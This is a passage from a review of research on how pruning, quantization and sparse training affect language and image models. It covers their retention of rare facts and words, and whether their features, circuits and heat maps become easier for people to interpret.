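The seven models with fewer than 2 billion weights that were available at 2.6 bits lost between 20% and 67% of their correct definitions. Of the 19 larger models, 15 lost at most 14%, one got much worse at both tasks, and three got almost everything wrong. Singh and colleagues couldn't tell whether those three files were faulty or 2.6 bits was too few for the models. At 4 bits, the standard files for models with at least a billion weights showed no significant loss.

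Defining a word is harder than copying it, so Singh and colleagues also tested definitions of 100 common words. Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 44% of its rare definitions but only 12% of its common ones. The loss was greater for rare words in all eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, and the difference was statistically significant in six. Of the rare words it had originally defined correctly, Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 57% of the rarest third and 37% of the least rare third.

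Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, tend to split rare words into several pieces, but this splitting doesn't seem to explain the damage. If it did, models with larger vocabularies, which split fewer words, should hold up better. Singh and colleagues found almost no correlation between vocabulary size and damage. The number of weights predicted damage much better, as one would expect if larger models have room to store rare words more securely.

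Models whose perplexity rose more generally lost more definitions, but perplexity was a poor guide to the damage in any particular model. It rose by nearly the same proportion in Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.0-H-1B, yet Qwen lost 4% of its definitions and Granite lost 44%. This audit is good evidence that compression harms knowledge of rare words most in small models. But a perplexity rise of 45% or more is also a large loss on ordinary text, so the averages already clearly showed damage.

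### Facts and reasoning in a pruned model

Pruned models seem to retain facts better than reasoning, although the audit suggests that facts are fragile, since a definition is a fact about a word. When von Rad and colleagues used Wanda to prune half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the model kept 84% of its original score on knowledge tests but only 40% of its score on reasoning tests. Its accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. With SparseGPT, the model kept 86% of its knowledge score and 48% of its reasoning score. Four-bit quantization with GPTQ kept almost all of the knowledge score and 81% of the reasoning score.

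Guessing inflates the 84%, as it did the knowledge scores of the distilled students. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, the pruned model's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. Guessing earns 25%, so the model kept

(40.6 − 25) / (61.4 − 25) = 43%

of its score above chance. The 40% for reasoning is also too high. One of its three tests is GPQA Diamond, where the pruned model scored 23.3%. That is no better than guessing, but it counts as 70% of the original score. On the two mathematics tests, where guessing earns almost nothing, the model kept about 25%. Reasoning still fell further than knowledge, but 43% and 25% are much closer than 84% and 40%.

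Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, rechecked 13 published rankings of which abilities fail first when models are damaged. When they corrected for guessing or compared tasks with the same answer format, nine of the rankings shrank, vanished or reversed.

Long solutions also have more steps where an error can occur. Suppose pruning lowers the probability of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99%, and a single mistake ruins the answer. For a solution with 100 steps, the success rate falls from 90% to 37%.

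The fall in reasoning is compatible with Li's finding that small models keep getting better at reasoning but not at recalling facts. Li compared finished models of different sizes, whose developers could use better training to fit more reasoning into the same number of weights. One-shot pruning damages the method the large network already uses without finding a shorter one. Similarly, a recipe missing a tenth of its words may be useless, even though a good cook could rewrite it in half the words. Facts are more like the entries in a phone book, where losing a tenth leaves the rest intact but nobody could rewrite the whole list in half the length. So facts can survive damage fairly well and still be the part of a network that can't be made shorter.

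Some of the loss in reasoning was also avoidable. Von Rad and colleagues guided the pruning with sample text that contained reasoning, which raised the pruned models' reasoning scores by up to 50%.

### Popular subjects and rare answers

Wu and colleagues applied 11 compression methods to their models and tested them on PopQA, a set of factual questions that they grouped by the popularity of the subject. In nearly every case, the compressed models kept a smaller share of their original accuracy on popular subjects than on obscure ones. If compression removed rare facts first, we would expect the opposite.

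Popular subjects still had the highest accuracy. For example, if accuracy falls from 50% to 35% on popular subjects and from 15% to 12% on obscure ones, the model keeps 70% of its accuracy on popular subjects and 80% on obscure ones. With most 4-bit methods, the share kept in every group was within about 5 percentage points of the overall share. With pruning in fixed patterns, the share kept on obscure subjects was 23 to 40 points above the overall share. The trend was less consistent on a second set of questions.

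Wang and Bagci offer two explanations. The first is that a question about a popular subject can have an obscure answer, such as a famous film's little-known director. The second is that models get some obscure questions right without having stored the answer. A model that outputs "politician" for every unfamiliar name will sometimes be right, and may still be right after heavy damage.

They used capital cities to test the importance of common answers. They damaged eight models, with up to 32 billion weights, in seven ways. Three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. The other four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, disabling neurons and removing layers. They included a country only if the undamaged model had answered every question about it correctly, and they counted how often the country and its capital occurred together in a large collection of text.

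Pairs that occurred together less often failed sooner in all eight models, with a median correlation of 0.42 between frequency and survival. For science questions, the correlation between the frequency of the answer and its survival was 0.38. The correlation was only 0.08 when the models had to look up a code in the prompt, which doesn't require them to remember anything. More common capitals still survived longer when Wang and Bagci held the frequency of the country constant, but the frequency of the country made no consistent difference when they held the frequency of the capital constant.

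This may explain Wu and colleagues' result, but Wang and Bagci didn't test their explanation on the PopQA questions. When Wu and colleagues removed 5% of a model's layers, 19% of its originally correct answers about obscure subjects became wrong, compared with 38% to 40% of its other correct answers. Lucky guesses may account for some of that difference, but nobody has shown how much. So there is fairly good evidence that compression removes facts with rare answers first, but the evidence is weak or contrary for facts where only the subject is rare.

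A correlation of about 0.4 also means that frequency leaves most of the variation between facts unexplained. Whether a fact had survived random damage was a better predictor of whether it would survive compression, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71.

### Calibration text and thin margins

Compression methods such as Wanda and GPTQ may neglect rare inputs because the sample of text they use, called calibration data, contains few of them. Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or roughly 200,000 words. A typical word from Singh and colleagues' rare set has about a one in twenty chance of appearing in a random sample of that size, so a weight that matters only for that word would usually look useless.

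Other methods keep the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Suppose the activation along one direction is 1 or −1 on every token, while the activation along another is zero except on one token in 10,000, where it is 10. The first direction has a variance of 1 and the second about 0.01, so these methods would discard the second even if the network needed it to recall an obscure fact. *Beyond Variance* (2026) found evidence that discarded low-variance directions encode specific facts.

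*Frequency Matters* (Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) chose calibration passages that together contained as many different words as possible. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.7 on 11 benchmarks before compression. The wider vocabulary raised its average after light pruning from 61.5 to 62.2, and its average after 4-bit quantization with GPTQ from 59.3 to 60.2. This recovered about a fifth of the loss from pruning and a sixth of the loss from quantization. The benchmarks were ordinary ones, so it is unclear whether the model did better on rare words in particular.

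Calibration data can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Bagci found that rare facts also fail first under random damage, which uses no calibration data. Whole tasks also failed in much the same order under compression as under random damage to the same model, with a median correlation of 0.875. Wang and Bagci describe this order with the formula

share of the score that remains = e^(−n × h),

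where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task. If one task is three times as fragile as another, damage that leaves the sturdier task with 90% of its score leaves the fragile one with 0.9³, or 73%. Damage that leaves the sturdier task with 50% leaves the fragile one with only 12.5%.

They suggest that fragility depends on the margin, which is the difference in log-probability between the right answer and its strongest rival. Damage shifts the margin by a random amount, and the answer stays right unless the shift makes the margin negative. In their data, fragility was roughly proportional to 1/margin², so halving a task's margin would make the task about four times as fragile. Rare facts may fail first simply because their margins are small. But when models had to write out the answers, the margins on individual facts were poor predictors of which facts the models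 would still get right.

These results all apply to short answers. The order in which tasks failed was less stable for longer tasks, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems step by step. GPTQ also damaged tasks in different orders in different models.

### Explaining a network that has lost its exceptions

Suppose a network forms most English plurals by adding "s", but also produces "mice", "oxen" and a few hundred other exceptions. If compression removes the exceptions, the network produces "mouses" but still gets most nouns right. The short explanation "it adds an 's'" would then be true of the compressed network and would predict most of the original's answers, but a full explanation of the original would still need the list of exceptions.

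Losses on rare inputs suggest that the weights or digits that compression removes may have supported many small exceptions, each too rare to affect average performance much. If so, the compressed network is simpler partly because it does less, and a short explanation of it would describe a different function from the one the original network computes.

The exceptions may also matter more often than "rare" suggests, because inputs that are individually rare can be common as a group. Singh and colleagues cite a 1988 study which found that 53 to 68 of every thousand words in adult books, magazines and newspapers fall outside the ten thousand most common, so readers meet such a word every few lines.

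Adding random noise to a network's weights also makes rare facts fail first, even though it deletes no weights. The exceptions may therefore be spread thinly across the whole network instead of sitting in the weights that pruning removes. If so, pruning still changes the function the network computes, but examining the deleted weights wouldn't reveal what the network had lost.

A model can also give a wrong answer while still holding the information. Wang and Bagci asked damaged models to write each answer twice, separated by a comma. When a model failed at this, it could still give the right answer in the ordinary way 69% of the time. Singh and colleagues cite research that distinguishes models in which the original computation still runs with added noise from those in which parts of it stop working. In a model with added noise, an explanation of the original mechanism could still be broadly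 correct, even though some answers have changed.

Gentle compression may preserve the exceptions. In Singh and colleagues' audit, 4-bit models with at least a billion weights kept their rare definitions, though Wu and colleagues found changed answers at 4 bits, which suggests that other facts may be preserved less reliably. But 4-bit quantization keeps every weight, so it does little to shorten an explanation. Pruning away most of a network would leave much less to explain, but evidence from image classifiers suggests that it also changes more of the network's answers.

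Average performance may become an even weaker guide as models improve. If someone destroyed 95% of the circuits in a weak language model, its predictions would probably get much worse. A much stronger model might still predict common text fairly well with only 5% of its circuits, because each of the others might handle something rare. An explanation of the remaining circuits would then account for most of the model's predictions but leave out much of what made it stronger.

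Some interpretability researchers have suggested this possibility, but it is a conjecture. The rare-word audit offers little support for it, since larger models kept more of their definitions than smaller ones at the same precision. However, quantization had removed digits from those models' weights rather than whole circuits, and defining a rare word is much easier than many of the tasks that separate strong models from weak ones.

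## Are compressed networks easier to understand?

A compressed network that has lost some rare abilities could still help interpretability if what remained were easier for people to understand. Researchers have tested this by compressing networks trained in the ordinary way and comparing the parts of the compressed networks with those of the originals.

### Units that match concepts

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Jonathan Frankle and David Bau considered three possibilities. Pruning might make a network easier to interpret by removing surplus weights that obscure a simpler function. It might make the network harder to interpret by forcing each unit to represent more concepts. Or it might not affect interpretability until it began to reduce accuracy.

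They used network dissection, which relies on images in which people have labelled the pixels that show each object, texture, colour or scene. The method marks the places where a unit is most active and compares them with the labels. It counts the unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap is more than 5% of the total area that the marks and labels cover. For example, if a unit's marks cover 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 3,000 and 400 of these pixels are in both, the overlap is 400 out of 3,600, or 11%, so the unit counts as a dog detector.

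Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50 in rounds, each time resetting the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and examined 2,048 units in its last group of layers. The number of concept detectors stayed level until about 83% of the weights had been removed, and fell only slightly until more than 90% had been. Accuracy changed in much the same way.

This supports the third possibility. If surplus weights had been hiding concepts, the number of detectors should have risen as those weights were removed, and it didn't. By this measure, a network with a sixth of its weights was as hard to interpret as the original. Pruning also made existing labels less reliable. After 89% of the weights were removed, nearly 80% of the original detectors still detected something, but only about 70% of those detected the same concept as before, so little more than half of the original labels would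 still have applied.

Because Frankle and Bau deleted individual weights, the number of units stayed the same. They suggested that removing whole filters might leave a higher proportion of interpretable units. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) tried three kinds of pruning, including whole-filter pruning, on GoogLeNet, another image classifier. They automatically scored how easily an observer could predict a unit's behaviour from examples. A unit scores high if new images that activate it strongly look similar to earlier images that did so. The score's correlation with the pruning rate was 0.092, which they regard as no significant relationship.

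The score was also high for some networks that classified only 0.1% of images correctly, which is chance for a thousand classes. As von Rad and Seuffert point out, a network that mainly tells colours apart could have very predictable units but be unable to recognise objects. The score measures how predictable individual units are, not how the network combines them into an answer.

### A vision transformer at five levels

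Zhang studied both individual units and how they combine. The main subject was DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. Zhang pruned it to 70% or 90% sparsity, mostly with Wanda, and then trained it further to recover accuracy. The control was the original network, given the same further training without pruning. The original was 83.7% accurate, the control 81.6%, and the pruned networks 80.4% at 70% sparsity and 61.5% at 90%.

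The table compares these networks at five levels, using the versions that received further training on labels.

| Level | Measure | Original | Control | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Modularity (higher is simpler) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neurons | How well they separate a class (higher is simpler) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| SAE features | How well they separate a class (higher is simpler) | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
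| Circuits | Share of nodes needed (lower is simpler) | 15.0% | about 15.2% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Heat maps | Advantage over a random map (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

A network's weights are modular if its units fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Zhang divided the units in each block of neurons into 12 groups and measured the share of each group's connection strength that led outside it. The modularity figure is the total of these shares in a shuffled copy of the weights minus the total in the real network. Pruning to 70% doubled it, from 0.27 to 0.54. But 0.54 is a total over 12 groups, so the share leading outside was on average only 4.5 percentage points lower than in the shuffled copy. Most of the increase came from the pattern of deleted weights. When Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights, keeping that pattern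 fixed, the figure was 0.33.

Neurons and SAE features are scored by how reliably their activations distinguish images of one class from other images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neurons in the 70% pruned network are less selective than those in the original, but this can't be attributed to pruning, because further training without pruning reduced the score from 0.853 to 0.773. The pruned network scored slightly higher than this control. In a second, similar transformer, pruning had the opposite effect on neurons. For most of the neuron, feature and heat-map measures, further training changed the results at least as much as pruning to 70% did.

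### Making circuits comparable

Finding circuits is the most direct test of whether a network's decisions have become simpler. Zhang divided the transformer into 74,160 nodes and searched for a circuit for each of 100 image classes. Each circuit had to be a small set of nodes that could reproduce the network's own answer to whether an image belonged to the class, with every other node fixed at its average value.

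To compare circuits at equal fidelity, Zhang needed a better measure than simple agreement, which is misleading when a network rarely chooses the class. If a network labels 10 of 100 images "alligator", a circuit that never answers "alligator" agrees with it 90% of the time. Zhang therefore used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

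The useless alligator circuit has a kappa of zero because chance alone would also produce 90% agreement. For each class, Zhang found the lowest kappa among the circuits being compared and trimmed the others until they matched it. This reduced the original network's real alligator circuit from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

Layer normalization causes another distortion. In this step, a transformer divides a set of activations by their spread so that the next layer receives inputs of a standard size. Fixing most nodes at their averages reduces the spread. If it falls from 10 to 2, the remaining nodes contribute five times as much as they did in the full network. A few nodes can then produce an effect that normally takes many, and the circuit looks smaller than the part of the full network that produces the same behavior. To prevent this, Zhang always divided by at least the spread that the full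 network had on the same image.

This correction changes whether the pruned networks' circuits appear larger or smaller than the original's. Zhang compared the original with two pruned networks that had recovered through distillation, using 20 of the classes. With the correction, the pruned networks' circuits were 0.77 percentage points larger than the original's at 70% sparsity and 0.29 points larger at 90%. Without it, they appeared 0.18 and 2.32 points smaller, though neither reduction was statistically clear.

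### Fewer weights but no fewer nodes

At equal fidelity and with the correction, the original network's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes on average, or about 11,100. The circuits of the four networks pruned with Wanda were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, or roughly 420 to 620 more nodes. In a separate comparison with the control, further training added 0.24 points and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits by 2.12 points. Zhang varied the search in several ways, but none gave a statistically clear reduction in circuit size.

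Circuits for different classes didn't become more separate either. In the original network, 2.7% of the nodes belonged to at least 90% of the class circuits, compared with 2.8% to 3.1% in the networks pruned with Wanda.

Counting weights gives the opposite answer. The circuits in the pruned networks had about a third as many weights as those in the original network at 70% sparsity, and about a ninth as many at 90%. But pruning removed weights everywhere, so this is weak evidence about the circuits in particular. The circuits made up 22.8% of the weights in the original network and a slightly larger share of the weights that survived pruning, 24.2% at 70% sparsity and 24.9% at 90%.

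Suppose a circuit has ten nodes with ten incoming weights each. Deleting 70 of the 100 weights still leaves ten nodes, and a reader has to work out what each one does. A node can be left out of the explanation only if the network works without it, and removing some of the node's connections doesn't make it unnecessary.

Pruning could still make each node easier to interpret by leaving it with fewer inputs, which a count of nodes would miss. In this transformer, a neuron with 768 inputs keeps about 230 at 70% sparsity and 77 at 90%. But even 77 is a lot to take in, and the neurons that Zhang measured were no more selective than those in the original network. The circuits are also very large to begin with. Nobody could keep 11,000 nodes in mind, whereas the quotation-mark circuit that Gao and colleagues found had 12.

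A small experiment with handwritten digits also suggests that the number of weights is a poor guide to readability. Researchers pruned a network from about 26,000 weights to 539 and drew the remaining computation as a graph, which was still too tangled to follow. They then pruned only the later layers, because they could display the first layer's weights as pictures. This version kept 95% of the original weights, but they found it much easier to read.

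### Checking that the circuits matter

Comparing circuits is useful only if they contain what the network relies on. To test this, Zhang pruned the transformer to 70% in one step, with no further training. For each class, Zhang then restored deleted weights between nodes in that class's original circuit and measured how much of the lost log-probability for the right answer came back.

After pruning with Wanda, restoring these weights undid 93% of the total damage across the 100 classes, although they made up only 3.6% of the weights in the transformer's main layers. After magnitude pruning, restoring them undid 81%. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or between randomly chosen nodes, undid at most 42%. Accuracy on alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% once Zhang restored the weights in the alligator circuit.

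This is good evidence that the circuits contain what each class depends on. The circuits also help explain Hooker and colleagues' finding that pruning harms some classes more than others. Classes with larger circuits in the original network tended to lose more accuracy at 90% sparsity, with a correlation of about 0.4.

The evidence that pruned networks have slightly larger circuits is weaker than the evidence that their circuits are no smaller. When Zhang fixed a random 10% of nodes at their average values, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the networks at 70% sparsity kept about half, and those at 90% kept almost none. Pruned networks may therefore need larger circuits only because they lose more accuracy when the search fixes the nodes outside the circuit. When Zhang gave those nodes values from other images instead, the circuits at 70% sparsity were still larger than the original's,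 but those at 90% were not clearly different in size.

Zhang's explanation is that pruning removes weights from a computation that the network has already organised during dense training. Wanda and magnitude pruning both select weights without regard to which classes they serve, so nothing in either method favours gathering a class's computation into fewer nodes. Training a network to be sparse from the start could have a different effect, and language models trained that way have circuits with about 16 times fewer edges. Zhang also cites a method that rewrites a trained language model's weights as products of sparse matrices, which creates new units and produces smaller circuits. The negative result therefore applies only to deleting weights after training, and it comes from two closely related image classifiers.

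### Whether old features still apply

For language models, most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B with Wanda. SAEs trained on the original models worked nearly as well on the pruned models as new SAEs trained on the pruned models themselves. The pruned models therefore probably use much the same features as the originals, which leaves no less to understand.

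How well an old SAE works depends on how much pruning changes the activations it reads. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, proved an upper limit on the SAE's error that grows with

ε² = average of ‖ΔW x‖²,

where x is a layer's input and ΔW is the change that pruning makes to its weights. In the earlier example of two weights, deleting the one that Wanda picks changes the output by 1 and adds 1 to ε², while deleting the one that magnitude pruning picks changes it by 5 and adds 25. SAEs held up better under Wanda and SparseGPT than under magnitude pruning. Middle layers were the most sensitive under all three methods.

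An SAE can also fail without obvious signs. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili note that the overall score can be 0.99 even when 5% of features behave incorrectly, as long as the others compensate. A feature might stop responding to its concept, or still respond but no longer affect the output. Someone who relied on the old labels would then misdescribe the pruned model.

### Rare features and damaged models

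Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained separate SAEs on original and pruned versions of three language models with 1 or 2 billion weights. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match and pointed in nearly the same direction. They then sorted the original features by how often they were active. Rare features survived better than frequent ones in nearly every comparison:

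| Model and pruning | Perplexity | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 64.2 → 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 64.2 → 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |

Many of these models were badly damaged. A model with a perplexity of 34,020 can hardly predict text, so its features reveal little about useful compression. The first row is the most informative because that model still worked fairly well. Rare features also survived better in that model.

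This doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that compression removes rare facts first, because a rare feature isn't the same thing as a rare fact, and survival here means only that two SAEs found similar directions. Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features had more effect on the model's predictions. They switched off the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The average effects of the two groups differed by at most 1.2%, so survival didn't predict causal importance.

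The method may also favour rare features. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model from different random starting weights, only 1% to 4% of the features matched. Far more matched when they compared original and pruned models using SAEs with the same starting weights. Training rarely updates a feature that is seldom active, so it may stay close to its starting direction in both SAEs and match for that reason. Repeating the comparison with different starting weights would help show how much of the pattern comes from pruning.

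As Borobia and colleagues pruned Gemma 3 1B with Wanda, SAEs became better at reconstructing its activations. The share of variation they failed to reconstruct fell from 37% to 24% at 60% sparsity. But the model's perplexity was by then above 110,000, so its activations may have become easier to describe because the model was doing so much less. In Llama 3.2 1B, pruning made the activations harder to reconstruct.

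### Quantization damage that perplexity misses

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, avoided the problem of matching two SAEs by keeping one fixed. Duan ran the same text through the original and quantized versions of a model, read both with the original's SAE, and correlated each feature's activations in the two versions. A feature survived if the correlation was above 0.9. For Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

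| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of the features no longer met the standard. At 6 bits, nearly half failed to meet it, while perplexity rose by only 4%. Most of these features were blurred rather than lost, and none had a correlation below 0.5. Features with weak activations were the most vulnerable. Pruning about 16% of the weights raised perplexity by a similar amount and damaged mostly the same features.

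The percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. In a smaller model at 6 bits, 80% of features survived with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with a cutoff of 0.95. Duan used plain rounding with one scale per neuron, so the 4-bit result is probably worse than with a method such as GPTQ. Perplexity was high even before quantization, at 459 in the main test and 46 in a second test that gave the model more context. That makes the small improvement at 7 bits hard to interpret, though it appeared in both tests. Duan didn't check whether the blurred features had different effects on the model's output.

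Even so, the study is a reason to recheck explanations after quantization. An SAE feature that helps detect a behaviour in the original model may be less reliable in the quantized model that users run. The study doesn't suggest that quantized models are easier to interpret, since a blurred version of a feature is unlikely to be clearer than the original.

### Heat maps and human readers

All of these measures are stand-ins for human understanding. In *Less Is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) instead gave people 37,500 small tasks on Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid jobs. The tasks used heat maps, which colour the parts of a photograph that most influenced a network's answer. The maps came from VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and from versions with a half, a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of those weights. Some tasks had correct answers, while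 in others, people chose which of two maps seemed more reasonable.

People did better with heat maps from the network that had lost half its weights than with maps from the original, and they judged them more reasonable. Heavier pruning had negative effects. This is the best evidence that mild pruning can help human readers, but it is limited. The half-sized network was also more accurate, which may be why its maps looked more sensible. Heat maps also show only which parts of an image a network used, not how it used them. A map that highlights a dog's face will look reasonable to most people, but it doesn't show how the network distinguishes a terrier from a spaniel.

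Automatic tests of heat maps give mixed results on pruning. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that moderate pruning made the maps of a small image classifier more focused and more faithful. In *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues tested networks that estimate depth and label the parts of a scene. Faithfulness stayed about the same until sparsity was high, then fell for networks that had lost whole groups of weights.

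Faithfulness tests often hide the parts of an image that a map marks as important and measure how much the network's output changes. Zhang found that pruned networks lose confidence faster whichever pixels are hidden, so their maps can score well merely because the networks are fragile. In Zhang's experiments, pruning improved the raw deletion score but shrank the maps' advantage over random ones from 0.18 to 0.01 at 90% sparsity.

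Whether quantization seems to change a network's explanation can also depend on how researchers draw the heat map. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), heat maps from a 4-bit version of the classifier DenseNet-161 had a correlation of about 0.98 with those from the original under two methods. For MobileNet-V2, the correlation was 0.75 under one method and 0.28 under the other.

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, asked 48 people to rate explanations that language models had written for their own answers. Quantization lowered the ratings for coherence and trustworthiness by up to 8.5%, a difference that a language model acting as judge largely did not detect. But these explanations may not match how the model produced its answers, so the ratings reflect the quality of the writing more than how easy the mechanism is to understand.

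A more direct test would give people equal time to study circuits from an original network, a pruned one, and an unpruned one given the same further training as the pruned one, then ask them to predict which new inputs each network would get wrong. None of these studies did this. Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists comes closest, but it concerned a network they had trained to be sparse.

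## Networks trained to be sparse so that people can read them

A network trained with few connections might organise its computation differently from one pruned after training. Gao and colleagues tested this in November 2025, and their small language models contain some of the most readable circuits found so far.

### Training with few connections

Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. After every training update, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense networks and steadily reduced the share of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. A weight that had been set to zero could return if a later update made it large enough, so the network's connections could change during training.

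Training a network to be sparse is meant to reduce superposition, which many researchers think is the main reason dense networks are hard to read. A network with superposition represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. If a neuron can have only a few connections, spreading a concept out uses up connections that the network needs for other things.

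To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they trained a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while holding the loss at 0.15, so the circuit typically gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

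Some of that difference may be automatic, since every node in a sparse model has fewer edges. But another researcher replicated the method in February 2026 on models trained on simple English stories, and counted nodes instead. All the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks, but only some did on the third. Zhang found no such reduction in nodes after pruning vision transformers that were already trained, so sparsity during training does seem to matter.

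### Closing a string

The quotation-mark circuit relies on the fact that an opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token, so `("` and `('` are two different tokens. It works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive on both tokens, so it detects that a quotation has opened. Another is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it records which kind of mark opened it.
2. In a later layer, an attention head at the end of the text looks for the token where the detector was active, and copies the value of the other neuron from there.
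3. If the copied value is positive, the model predicts a double quotation mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

An attention head weights each earlier token by comparing its "key" with a "query" from the current token. Here the query is nearly constant and the key is the quotation detector, so the head attends to an opening quotation mark whatever the current token is.

That accounts for all 12 nodes and 9 edges. Only 41 edges in total connect the two neurons and the head's key and value channels to the rest of the network, whereas a single neuron in a dense network can have thousands of connections. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance. The labels are less exact outside the task, because some of these nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

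### Counting brackets

Another task is to close a Python list with `]`, or with `]]` if it is nested inside another list. The model detects each opening bracket, and an attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

Averaging is a poor way to count opening brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the model classifies a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. In 10 tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model gets both right. But a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens averages only 0.05, so the model classifies it as simple.

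Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake on long lists, and the unpruned network does make it. They also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list would raise the average and make the model close the list twice, and it did. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake, so reading the sparse circuit made it possible to predict a mistake in a network whose circuits nobody had read.

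The dense models may use a similar average, but they could also lose track of brackets in long lists for other reasons. The published circuit also simplifies the network. Its diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The researchers also left out 59 other channels and neurons, with another 1,217 edges, that seemed largely redundant.

They studied three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, was only partly readable.

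### What readable networks cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Modern AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. The H100, a widely used chip, does about 989 trillion operations a second this way and about 60 trillion otherwise. In Gao and colleagues' tests, skipping the zero weights saved time only when fewer than 1% of weights were nonzero. They expect that networks with irregularly scattered zeros will never be as efficient as dense ones.

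Among models with the same total number of weights, counting the zeros, sparser ones had smaller circuits but were worse at predicting code. Training on more data didn't remove this tradeoff, because it improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

The method has not yet worked well beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even a fairly small modern language model has billions of weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists this as a challenge.

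People's time is another limit. Each circuit takes a researcher about a day, so a thousand equally simple behaviours would take one person roughly four years. Gao and colleagues hope that AI systems can do more of this work, but acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Why a larger network can be easier to read

When Gao and colleagues kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the network wider, it became more capable and easier to interpret. A million nonzero weights give each neuron 1,000 connections on average in a network of 1,000 neurons, but only 100 in a network of 10,000. The wider network can use separate neurons for separate concepts, and there are more possible ways to connect its neurons.

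Gao and colleagues describe the approach as using many more neurons, each with far fewer connections. Such a network has more parameters by the usual count, which includes those set to zero, and takes more bits to store, but a reader has fewer things to keep in mind. The total number of parameters is therefore the wrong measure of how hard a network is to understand, and reducing it can make the network harder to read.

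Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, showed this directly with a different kind of sparsity. They trained a small model on children's stories and left its weights dense, but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each of its main neuron layers to be active on any token. They then had a language model describe what activates a neuron, and tested whether the description could identify new passages that activate it. The descriptions were right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Descriptions of neurons in a dense model with the same loss and an eighth as many neurons were right 61% of the time. A dense model with the full 8,192 neurons per layer reached 67%, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than width.

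Korznikov and colleagues then compressed one of these layers by distilling it into 1,024 dense neurons. The smaller layer reproduced the original's outputs with an error of about 8%, but each new neuron mixed many of the original ones. About 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of what each new neuron responded to. For example, one new neuron combined a neuron for body parts after the word "own", one for verbs after "they", and one for expressions of time after "upon".

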